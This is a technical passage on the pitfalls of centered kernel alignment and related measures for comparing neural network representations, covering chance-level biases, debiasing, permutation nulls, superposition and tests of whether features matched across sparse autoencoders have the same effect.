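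CKA became standard after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues compared it with the alternatives in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They argued against measures that are unaffected by every invertible linear map, because such measures give nearly any two sets of activation vectors the same score when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with measures based on canonical correlation. This advantage did not extend to Transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

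The main alternatives are:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combinations of dimensions that correlate best between the networks and averages their correlations, so it ignores any invertible linear map.
- SVCCA, which Lan and colleagues applied to decoder directions, does the same after discarding directions of low variance.
- Procrustes distance rotates one set of vectors as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining gap.
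- Representational similarity analysis correlates the two networks' rankings of the distances between inputs.
- Mutual nearest neighbours counts how many of an input's $k$ closest inputs are the same in both networks.

### Too few inputs for the width

Unrelated networks score close to 1 when the layers have many more dimensions than there are inputs. To see why, suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows and $d$ columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is a sum of $n$ random products, so its square averages $n$. The numerator of CKA is the sum of these squares over all $d^2$ entries, so it is about $nd^2$.

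In $X^{\top}X$, the $d$ diagonal entries are each about $n$, and the remaining entries, roughly $d^2$ of them, again have squares that average $n$. The squared entries therefore add up to about $n^2d + nd^2$. The same is true of $Y^{\top}Y$, which gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{n^2d + nd^2} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For layers with 4,096 dimensions, this chance level is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 for randomly generated data with 8,192 dimensions and 200 inputs, the same value the formula gives.

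Unrelated networks can score high because of the diagonals of $K$ and $L$. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors have similar lengths and are almost perpendicular to each other. Both matrices then have large, nearly equal numbers on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. They look alike only because each input is similar to itself in both networks.

The bias remains when the networks really are similar. If their CKA would be $c$ with unlimited data, random data of this kind give about

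$$c + (1-c)\,\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 would be measured as 0.85. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling, as for matched directions, recovers 0.25.

Real activation vectors vary more along some directions than others. For normally distributed data, the formula still holds if we replace $d$ with the effective number of dimensions, $d_{\text{eff}}$. A layer with 4,096 dimensions but a $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 100 has a chance level of only 0.09 with 1,000 inputs.

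The two networks can also differ in width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for this case, which is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_A}{n + d_A}}\ \sqrt{\frac{d_B}{n + d_B}}.$$

With one random matrix fixed at 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, widening the other from 10 to 250,000 dimensions raises the approximate CKA score from 0.07 to 0.71. A researcher comparing one network with increasingly wide ones could easily mistake such a rise for growing similarity.

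Debiased CKA fixes this problem by leaving out the diagonal. Set the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the sums of row $i$ in each matrix, and let $a$ and $b$ be the sums of all the entries. The estimator is

$$H(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i \ne j} K_{ij}L_{ij} + \frac{ab}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\sum_i a_i b_i}{n-2}\right],$$

and debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The first term compares the two networks on pairs of different inputs, and the other two terms do the centring. The score can be slightly negative when there is no similarity. For the random data of Tang and colleagues, debiasing lowered CKA from 0.976 to 0.001.

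Murphy and colleagues also tested the correction on real data, comparing image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. With magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was equally high whether or not the pictures were shuffled, so it did not measure how the brain responded to particular pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly above zero for correctly paired fMRI brain scans.

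### Unrelated language models after debiasing

Separately trained language models still score well above zero after debiasing. In a study of model fingerprinting, the task of telling whether one model derives from another, Tang and colleagues compared seven language models on 200 questions. None of the models derived from another, yet debiased CKA averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

With random weights, the same seven architectures still had an average debiased CKA of 0.46. Even untrained networks turn similar inputs into similar vectors, which probably explains much of that score. For a claim about what networks learn, 0.46 is therefore a better baseline than 0. Rescaling so that 0.46 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1 turns the 0.69 into about 0.43.

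The remaining similarity may well be real, since the models learned from similar text, but it doesn't reliably show whether two models share an origin. REEF, a published fingerprinting method, uses only 200 inputs and treats a CKA below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. With REEF's settings, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B had a debiased CKA of 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

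### Shuffling inputs to find the chance level

Debiasing only works for CKA. The calibration method of Gröger and colleagues, which shuffles how inputs are paired between the networks, works for any bounded similarity measure. If $s$ is the original score and $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(m)}$ are the scores from $m$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s\}}{m + 1}.$$

With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. Shuffling takes little compute for linear CKA because it only reorders the rows and columns of an already computed matrix. It took them about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

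The shuffling method assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the networks are unrelated, every way of pairing up their vectors is equally likely. Tokens from the same document violate this assumption because they tend to have similar vectors. As an extreme example, suppose there are 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the layers have 4,096 dimensions, and each network independently picks one random vector per document and gives it to every token in that document. The comparison has 100,000 tokens but only 100 distinct pairs of vectors, so CKA is about 0.98. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the documents and gives a chance level of about 0.001, so the two unrelated networks appear almost identical.

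Debiasing also fails here, because it removes each token's product with itself but keeps its products with the other 999 tokens in the document. Tokens in real documents are less alike than these, so the error will be smaller but in the same direction.

Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. For text, a researcher can cut the documents to equal length and shuffle whole documents, keeping the tokens within each one in order. Using one token per document also works. Their experiments largely avoid the problem because they use one vector per image or caption.

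### Picking the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so many studies compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer networks give 1,024 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that with $M$ pairs of layers, the expected maximum for unrelated networks can exceed the chance average by an amount that grows at most as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. This growth is slow, and the similarity of neighbouring layers slows it further. But deeper networks are usually wider too, so the biases from width and from the number of layer pairs both raise the scores of large models.

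When this search for the highest score is repeated on shuffled data to build the null distribution, each shuffle should apply to every layer of the second network at once. Those layers resemble each other, and shuffling them separately would destroy that resemblance and give the wrong distribution for the maximum. With random data, the uncorrected maximum was clearly higher for 128-layer networks than for two-layer networks, while the corrected maximum stayed about the same.

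### Which claims of convergence survived

These biases matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 captioned images. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 image models (204 pairs) and took the highest score across layers for each pair.

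The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the ability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

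Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, probably because debiasing does not correct for the search over layers. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for $k = 10$, and does not depend on the width, so calibration had little to correct.

All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, which supports the claim that image and language models have something in common. Only the neighbourhood measures support the claim that they grow more similar with ability. Even on those measures, the models match in which inputs are close together but not in how close they are. A version of CKA that considers only very short distances scored no better than chance for most pairs. Video models showed the same contrast, with a clear trend in shared neighbours only for the larger ones.

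Gröger and colleagues have good evidence that the published trend in CKA was mostly an artefact, but weaker evidence that no such trend exists. The 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, so a correlation of 0.45 could be noise or a real but modest trend. Some models also had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Repeating the analysis with 100,000 inputs would greatly reduce the chance level that has to be subtracted.

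### A few large components

CKA can also be high because two networks agree on one or two directions of very high variance. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variances of the principal components of one network and $\mu_j$ those of the other, and let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between component $i$ and component $j$ over the inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA equals

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

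CKA weights the similarity between each pair of components by the product of their variances, so large components count for far more than their share of the variance. Suppose one component in each network accounts for half the variance and 100 equal components account for the rest. If the networks agree only on the large component, CKA is still 0.99.

CKA can stay close to 1 even when the vectors lose important information. In the example with four texts, stretching the language axis of network A tenfold moves French news to $(10, 1)$. Setting the second coordinate to zero for every text then removes the distinction between news and recipes, but CKA between the stretched vectors before and after this change is 0.99995.

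Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this weakness when testing on BERT, an early language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, until each measure showed a bigger change than it did between models trained from different seeds. They also tested how well a simple classifier could identify a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

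| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| A weighted form of CCA | About 55% | 75% |

The weighted CCA looks best here because it is sensitive to small components, but that also makes it very sensitive to the seed. When two BERT models differed only by seed, layer 7 of one was, by this measure, less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance did consistently well across their wider tests.

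Large components are still a problem in some language models newer than BERT. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components hold 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where single activations reach about 8,000. In Llama 3 8B, single activations reach only 30 to 40, and explaining as much variance takes hundreds of components. A CKA of 0.95 could therefore reflect one direction or hundreds, depending on the model.

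One remedy is to remove the highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the top five. Five is an arbitrary number, so it would be sensible to report the score with and without those dimensions.

### Outlying inputs and deliberate shifts

A single input, like a single direction, can make CKA high for unrelated networks. Suppose two otherwise unrelated networks, with hundreds of dimensions each, both give one text out of 1,000 a vector 100 times as long as the rest. The dot product of that text's vector with itself is about 10,000, compared with about 1 for each other text, and CKA is above 0.99. Shuffling does not reveal the problem, because it usually pairs the extreme vector with an ordinary one, so the null scores are low and the real score looks meaningful. Debiasing removes the large entry because it lies on the diagonal of the similarity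 matrix. If two extreme texts have vectors that point the same way, though, the entry for that pair is off the diagonal, and debiasing does not remove it.

If only one of the networks has the outlier, CKA collapses instead. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a set of vectors with a copy in which one vector $x$ has moved a long way. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the two sets approaches

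$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{\text{average squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}.$$

With 10,000 inputs, an effective number of 100 dimensions and a vector of typical length, this is 0.001, even though 9,999 of the vectors are the same in both sets. Their theorem also covers shifting the vectors for a group of inputs. In a small image network, they moved the vectors for a group of pictures in a direction that did not affect classification. CKA fell almost to zero, although one linear classifier still classified both sets of vectors with over 90% accuracy.

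They then retrained the network to reach a chosen CKA while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all its layers look alike, or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They could even make a chart of CKA between layers look like a Christmas tree. In a network whose layers they had made to look alike, training had pushed part of one class of pictures far away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

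*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Models trained to have low CKA with each other achieved it, but their outputs stayed very similar.

These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter such shifts, and a single vector had to move very far before CKA dropped much. But some cases do arise in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the score without the inputs that have the longest vectors.

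CKA comparisons of trained and untrained networks are hard to interpret because their results differ. In one study, the early layers of a network trained on correct labels had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels and an untrained network, although the filters looked completely different. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks. A chance level estimated from untrained networks therefore has to come from the same architecture and layer as the score it corrects.

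### The choice of inputs

A CKA score compares two networks on a particular set of inputs and can change with the set. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. Pairs of models with a very high or very low average CKA scored about the same on every dataset, but the scores of pairs in the middle varied much more, so a middling score on one dataset is a poor basis for a general claim about two networks.

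The training method also mattered. Among models trained without labels, which ones were most alike changed less from dataset to dataset than among models trained to classify images or to match images with captions. Architecture and size made little difference.

Ciernik and colleagues found that a varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA on a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million images. REEF used far fewer inputs (200), as did the tests of convergence (1,024).

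### Why CKA cannot certify a decomposition

CKA can also compare the activation vectors that two SAEs reconstruct, but a high score doesn't show that the SAEs use the same features. If both reconstruct the same vectors perfectly, their outputs are identical and CKA is 1, whatever features they use. A full set of principal components also reconstructs every vector exactly, so it would score 1 against either of these SAEs.

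CKA can be high even when the reconstruction is poor. In the earlier example, where one component holds half the variance, an SAE that rebuilds only that component explains 50% of the variance. Its output still has a CKA of 0.995 with the original activations, and a CKA of 1 with the output of any other SAE that rebuilds only the same component. Comparing SAE outputs with CKA is at best a rough check on reconstruction, and the share of variance explained is a better one.

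CKA also ignores rotations of the codes, so comparing codes instead of reconstructions can still miss differences between features, even though each code belongs to a single feature. In the earlier pair of runs, the features span the same plane with axes 45 degrees apart. Run B's codes are always a rotated copy of run A's, so the inner product between any two inputs' codes is the same in both runs. CKA is therefore exactly 1, although no feature in one run matches a feature in the other with an absolute cosine above 0.71.

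ReLU codes cannot be negative, which rules out this rotation, but CKA still pools all the features into one score. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA does not identify which features two models share. Wide dictionaries also make the width bias worse, because each feature adds a dimension to the codes. For a layer with 768 dimensions and an SAE with 16,384 features, the chance level with 10,000 inputs could be as high as 0.62 for the codes, compared with 0.07 for the activation vectors. Correlated or very uneven codes would have a lower chance level.

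## Why the same scores can miss shared features

Small samples, searches over layers and a few large components can all make CKA too high, but it can also be far too low. Two networks with exactly the same features may still score close to zero, because CKA compares activation vectors, which depend on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has.

### The same four features, arranged differently

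Suppose two networks each have features for chess, cooking, law and football, but only two dimensions to store them in. Network A puts chess opposite cooking and law opposite football. Network B puts chess opposite law and cooking opposite football. Four texts, each on one topic, then have these activation vectors:

| Text | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| Cooking | $(-1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ |
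| Law | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(-1,\ 0)$ |
| Football | $(0,\ -1)$ | $(0,\ -1)$ |

In both networks, we can recover the right topic, with strength 1, by taking the inner product of a vector with each feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. But the networks represent different pairs of texts as opposites. The products of matching entries in the two matrices of inner products add up to 4, and the squared entries of each matrix add up to 8, so CKA is $4/8$, or 0.5.

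### What identical features can score

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive the general rule. Let both networks store the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, so that $n$ now counts features and not inputs. On an input with feature strengths $f$, the activation vectors are $Af$ and $Bf$, where the columns of $A$ and $B$ are the feature directions. Assume that the strengths have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. With many inputs, the average of $(Af)(Bf)^{\top}$ is then simply $AB^{\top}$, and the CKA formula becomes

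$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\|AB^{\top}\|_F^2}{\|AA^{\top}\|_F\,\|BB^{\top}\|_F} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(G_A)_{ij}\,(G_B)_{ij}}{\|G_A\|_F\,\|G_B\|_F}, \qquad G_A = A^{\top}A,\quad G_B = B^{\top}B.$$

The Gram matrices $G_A$ and $G_B$ list the inner products between the feature directions within each network. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices, so it measures how similar the features' lengths and the angles between them are in the two networks.

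To get a number, suppose the arrangements are unrelated, with every entry of $A$ and $B$ an independent random number of mean 0 and variance 1. The counting is then the same as for the chance level of unrelated networks, with features in place of inputs, and gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{m^2n}{mn^2 + m^2n} = \frac{m}{m+n}.$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the score is 0.045. With only 1,000 inputs, small-sample bias would raise it to roughly 0.45, but two networks with no features in common would score about 0.42.

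The features may still be fully recoverable. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees recovery from random projections when the number of measurements $m$ exceeds about $k\ln(n/k)$, up to a constant factor, where $n$ is the total number of features and $k$ is the number active. With 64 of 16,384 features active, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 355, less than half of $m = 768$.

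In simulations with 1,000 features, 2 to 64 of them active at a time, Liu and colleagues found that CKA followed the theory closely.

### A pair that shares less can score higher

Now let each network have $l$ features, of which a share $u$ also occurs in the other. The same counting gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_A}{m_A + l}}\ \sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_B + l}}.$$

With 1,000 features per network, about 50 of them active at a time, this gives:

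| Features shared | Dimensions of A | Dimensions of B | Expected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 | 150 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 450 | 450 | 0.22 |

Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations and call them rank inversion. The order flips because the first pair includes a much narrower network. If all the networks have the same width and number of features, the formula ranks pairs correctly.

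They suggest that this may be why larger models, which compress their features less, tend to have more similar activations. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the trend was no longer clear once Gröger and colleagues had calibrated CKA.

### Why networks trained alike score far higher

Real networks of this width score nowhere near 0.045. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained copies of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, on five kinds of text. There were five seeds for each kind, and the comparison used 243 English sentences from a brain-imaging study:

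| Training text | CKA between seeds, layers 5–12 | Effective dimensions, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.90 | 24 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 3 |
| C | 0.81 | 29 |
| Python | 0.71 | 41 |
| Assembly | 0.69 | 19 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 | 62 |

The small sample explains some of this. By the width formula, chance alone would give about 0.1 for the children's stories and 0.25 for random weights. Both values are probably higher in practice because sentences from the same passage share their context.

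Unequal feature variances have a larger effect. The 0.045 estimate is for 16,384 features that vary equally and independently. If feature $i$ has variance $v_i$, the estimate becomes $m/(m + n_{\text{eff}})$, where $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum v_i)^2/\sum v_i^2$ is the effective number of features. If $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 100, two random arrangements of the same features would have a CKA of 0.88.

Rewriting this in terms of the activation vectors gives $1 - d_{\text{eff}}/m$, which a researcher can estimate without knowing the features. With 24 effective dimensions out of 768, this expression equals 0.97, so random arrangement alone would barely lower the scores of the models trained on stories. A score of 0.045 would require about 734 effective dimensions. This calculation is not in the paper by Liu and colleagues, and it assumes that a feature is equally strong in both networks.

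Training also makes the arrangements less random. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to compress a set of known features. When the features were independent, the angles between them varied widely from seed to seed. When features co-occurred in a fixed cyclic pattern, different seeds gave nearly identical angles. In image classifiers, the angles between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. Those directions are in the final layer, where the labels constrain them, so inner layers may vary more.

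Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that correlated features can form clusters and rings, in which features that occur together reinforce each other. Two networks that learn from the same text see the same correlations, so they should tend towards similar Gram matrices.

A high score is not good evidence of shared features. In Parra's experiment, two networks trained on assembly were hardly more alike than two untrained ones, and the models trained on machine code scored 0.86 but had only about three effective dimensions.

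### Copies of the same unit

CKA can also fall when networks differ only in how many units they give to each feature. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, which asks when networks that solve the same task must become alike, prove this with a simple construction. Take two features whose strengths are uncorrelated and vary equally. Network A has $M$ copies of the unit for the first feature and one unit for the second, and network B has the reverse. Dividing the outgoing weights among the copies keeps both networks' outputs exactly the same. CKA is then

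$$\frac{2M}{M^2 + 1},$$

which is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. A linear map still converts either network's activation vectors into the other's without error. In a ReLU network, one can get the same effect without copies by multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $\sqrt{M}$ and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

A hundred copies is an extreme case, and the proof doesn't show how unevenly networks weight their features after training. Yamins and Nayebi prove that CKA returns to 1 if one first removes the copies and puts the features on a common scale, but this requires knowing which units are copies.

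They also prove a guarantee in the other direction. If linear CKA is close enough to 1, rotating and rescaling one network's vectors brings them close to the other's. In terms of effective dimensions, the unexplained share of the variance is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1 - \text{CKA})}{d_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $r$ is no larger than the two widths added together. For two layers of 768 dimensions with an effective number of 100, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees only that the map explains about 45% of the variance. Guaranteeing 90% would take a CKA of about 0.9997. The true fit may be much better than the guarantee, but scores of 0.8 or 0.9 guarantee nothing here.

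### Comparing recovered features

If the arrangement of features is the problem, an obvious remedy is to recover the features and compare them directly. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,024 features, 32 or 64 of them active. They measured alignment with linear regression, which also gives low scores on raw activations under superposition. A linear map from $m = 768$ random projections of $n = 16{,}384$ features to another such set would explain only about $m/n$, or 5%, of the variance.

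When encoders were trained with access to the true features, the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, as long as there were enough dimensions for recovery. This nearly follows from the setup, because the second network's activations are a linear function of the features. The more informative test used ordinary TopK SAEs trained only on activations. Their codes aligned much better than the raw activations did, though less well than in the supervised case.

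The SAEs had the correct width and number of active features, but nobody knows either value for a real network. Even the correct width may not be enough, since Choi and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered very little with 12,288 features in 768 dimensions.

Liu and colleagues compared layers of pretrained DINO and CLIP networks, two kinds of image model, on 50,000 pictures. In most of the 630 pairs of layers, one network's SAE codes predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. They take this as a sign that real networks use superposition.

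The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two SAEs were trained jointly, with a loss that rewarded each network's codes for reconstructing the other network's activations. The codes were therefore already good predictors of the target before the regression began. The codes also had twice as many dimensions as the activations and came from a nonlinear encoder, so they could have predicted better even without superposition. The paper describes no control with random SAEs.

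### Soft matching before and after disentangling

Longon and colleagues trained their SAEs separately, which makes the test cleaner. They began with pairs of toy networks that compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and differed only by seed. Even for features that both networks had learned, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a similarity below 0.5. Soft matching lets a unit divide its weight among several partners. Its scores were much higher for SAE codes than for neurons in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lower in those with 8, perhaps because the two networks in each pair had learned different features.

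They then compared seeds of two image networks, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT):

| Network and layer | Soft matching on codes, compared with neurons |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, intermediate | Lower |
| ResNet50, deep | Higher |
| ViT, intermediate | Higher |
| ViT, deep | Higher, with a larger gain |

Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers have sparser features and therefore more superposition, while in the intermediate ResNet50 layer the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits.

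Superposition could explain the score gains from SAEs, but so could rotation. Soft matching compares individual units, so it also gives a low score when two networks represent the same features along orthogonal directions that are rotated differently relative to their neurons. An SAE could undo that rotation and raise the score even without superposition.

Linear regression is unaffected by rotations, and its results were mixed. SAE codes generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did. They also improved predictions of one person's brain responses to pictures, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the ViT. But when codes were used to predict codes, the score was lower than for neurons in every case except the toy networks with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs.

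### A fair null for codes

Using codes removes the effect of each network's arrangement, but the codes depend on the SAE's seed. Paulo and Belrose found few features in common between two SAEs on the same layer, so codes from two different networks could disagree even if the networks had identical features.

Agreement can be lowest for the features that matter most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies five language models in which a single direction has very high variance. SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 5% to 11% of the 50 features most important to the model, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary, because they divided the high-variance direction among different sets of features. That direction could also bring raw CKA close to 1, so comparing codes instead can lower a score as well as raise it.

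Training two SAEs on the same network and comparing their codes measures this effect and gives a realistic ceiling for the score between networks. Restricting the comparison to stable features may also help. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their predictor ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a predictor that used only how often each feature was active.

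Codes also need their own null baseline, because they are wider and sparser than activations. Longon and colleagues compared the codes of a randomly initialised SAE on one network with those of a trained SAE on the other, which controls for width and sparsity on only one side. A stricter baseline would use untrained SAEs on both networks, with the same width and number of active features as the trained ones, and compare them in the same way.

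Sparsity doesn't always raise a score. When Yang and colleagues matched theorems from Lean 4 to Metamath, raw activations scored 0.21 and plain SAE codes only 0.10. Giving more weight to rare features raised the SAE's score to 0.66, but the random dictionary scored far lower with the same weighting. The gain therefore needed both learned features and the weighting, which comparing only weighted codes with raw activations would not have shown.

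### What a CKA score permits one to say

These rules assume a debiased score from a large, varied set of inputs, and a null from untrained networks of the same architecture:

| Result | What one can say about shared features |
|---|---|
| CKA no higher than the null | Nothing. The networks may share all their features or none, so match the features before claiming a difference. |
| CKA clearly above the null but well below 1 | The networks respond to some of the same differences between inputs. The score is not the percentage of features they share, and correlated features can raise it even if they share none. |
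| CKA very close to 1, even without the largest components and the longest vectors | A rotation and rescaling probably maps one layer closely onto the other. The networks hold much the same information, but their SAEs may still divide it into different features. |
| One pair scores higher than another | The first pair shares more features only if widths, numbers of features and effective dimensions are similar, and no network gives much more weight to particular features. |
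| Codes score higher than activations | The arrangement was probably hiding shared features, provided that the codes also beat untrained SAEs of the same width and sparsity. |
| Codes score lower than activations | The SAEs may be at fault. Compare the score with that of two SAEs trained on the same network. |

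## Testing whether matched features do the same thing

Comparing codes or decoder directions cannot show whether two features change the network's output in the same way, because it does not involve running the rest of the network. To test directly whether a feature from one run and its match from another work equally well for editing the network, a researcher can make each edit separately and compare the outputs.

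### The same direction on different inputs

Suppose a feature in run A and its match in run B both have the decoder direction $(1, 0)$, so their decoder cosine is 1. Run A's encoder direction is also $(1, 0)$, but run B's is $(1, -1)$. On the activation vector $(2, 0)$, both features have a code of 2. On $(2, 3)$, run A's code is still 2, but the inner product with run B's encoder direction is $-1$, so run B's code is 0. Removing run A's feature therefore changes both vectors, while removing run B's changes only the first.

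Absorption produces this pattern in real SAEs, as with the feature for words starting with "a". Different encoder offsets can also cause it, because the offset sets how strong an input must be to activate the feature.

### The output test

Li removes a feature from one SAE, separately removes its match from another, and compares the two changes in the network's output. Let $h$ be the activation vectors of an image at the layer where the SAE was trained, and let $g$ be the rest of the network. Feature $i$ contributes $a_i$, its code times its decoder direction on every image patch. The effect of removing it is

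$$\delta_i = g(h - a_i) - g(h).$$

For a match $j$ in the other SAE, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta_j - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2},$$

where both sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Identical effects give 0, and a match with no effect at all gives 1. Two effects of equal size pass if the angle between them is at most 29 degrees. The test is not symmetric, though. A match whose effect points the same way at half the size scores exactly 0.25 and just passes, but one at twice the size scores 1 and fails, so swapping the two runs can change the verdict.

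Li applied the test to the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP in three settings, with five SAEs in each. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, but all the SAEs trained on the same 4,000 photographs. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and used one-to-one matching to find their partners in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The scores come from 500 other photographs:

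| Network and layer | SAE features | Pairs that passed | Passed, among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, but between 11% and 41% of the pairs above that threshold failed. The usual standard for a shared feature therefore includes many pairs in which removing one feature has a different effect from removing the other.

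The passes were concentrated in particular features. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every comparison had an independent 12% chance of passing, we would expect fewer than one feature to do so.

These percentages probably depend more on the SAEs than on the two networks. On DINOv2 layer 11, where Li developed the test with 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed, and halving the width raised the share to 70%. The SAEs at layer 6 had 552 active features per patch, while the half-width SAEs had 76. Paulo and Belrose had also found less overlap in dictionaries that were wider or had more active features. In addition, 4,000 photographs supply only about a million distinct activation vectors, and more data might well raise all three shares.

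### Controls and combined replacements

None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. Li trained surrogate SAEs for two of the settings, and one of their 5,120 pairs passed. None of the 4,608 pairs passed when the matches among trained features were shuffled. The chance pass rate is therefore close to zero, so the measured pass rates don't need to be corrected for chance.

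Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept all the decoder directions but moved the encoders to different features. Every feature then had a decoder cosine of 1 with its partner in the copy, but no pair passed.

A feature could fail the test because the other SAE has split it into several features. Li tested this possibility with two kinds of replacement. The first is a sum of at most eight features from the other SAE, each chosen to bring the sum closer to the original contribution. The second is a ridge regression on all of that SAE's features.

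| Setting | Single match | Up to eight features | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

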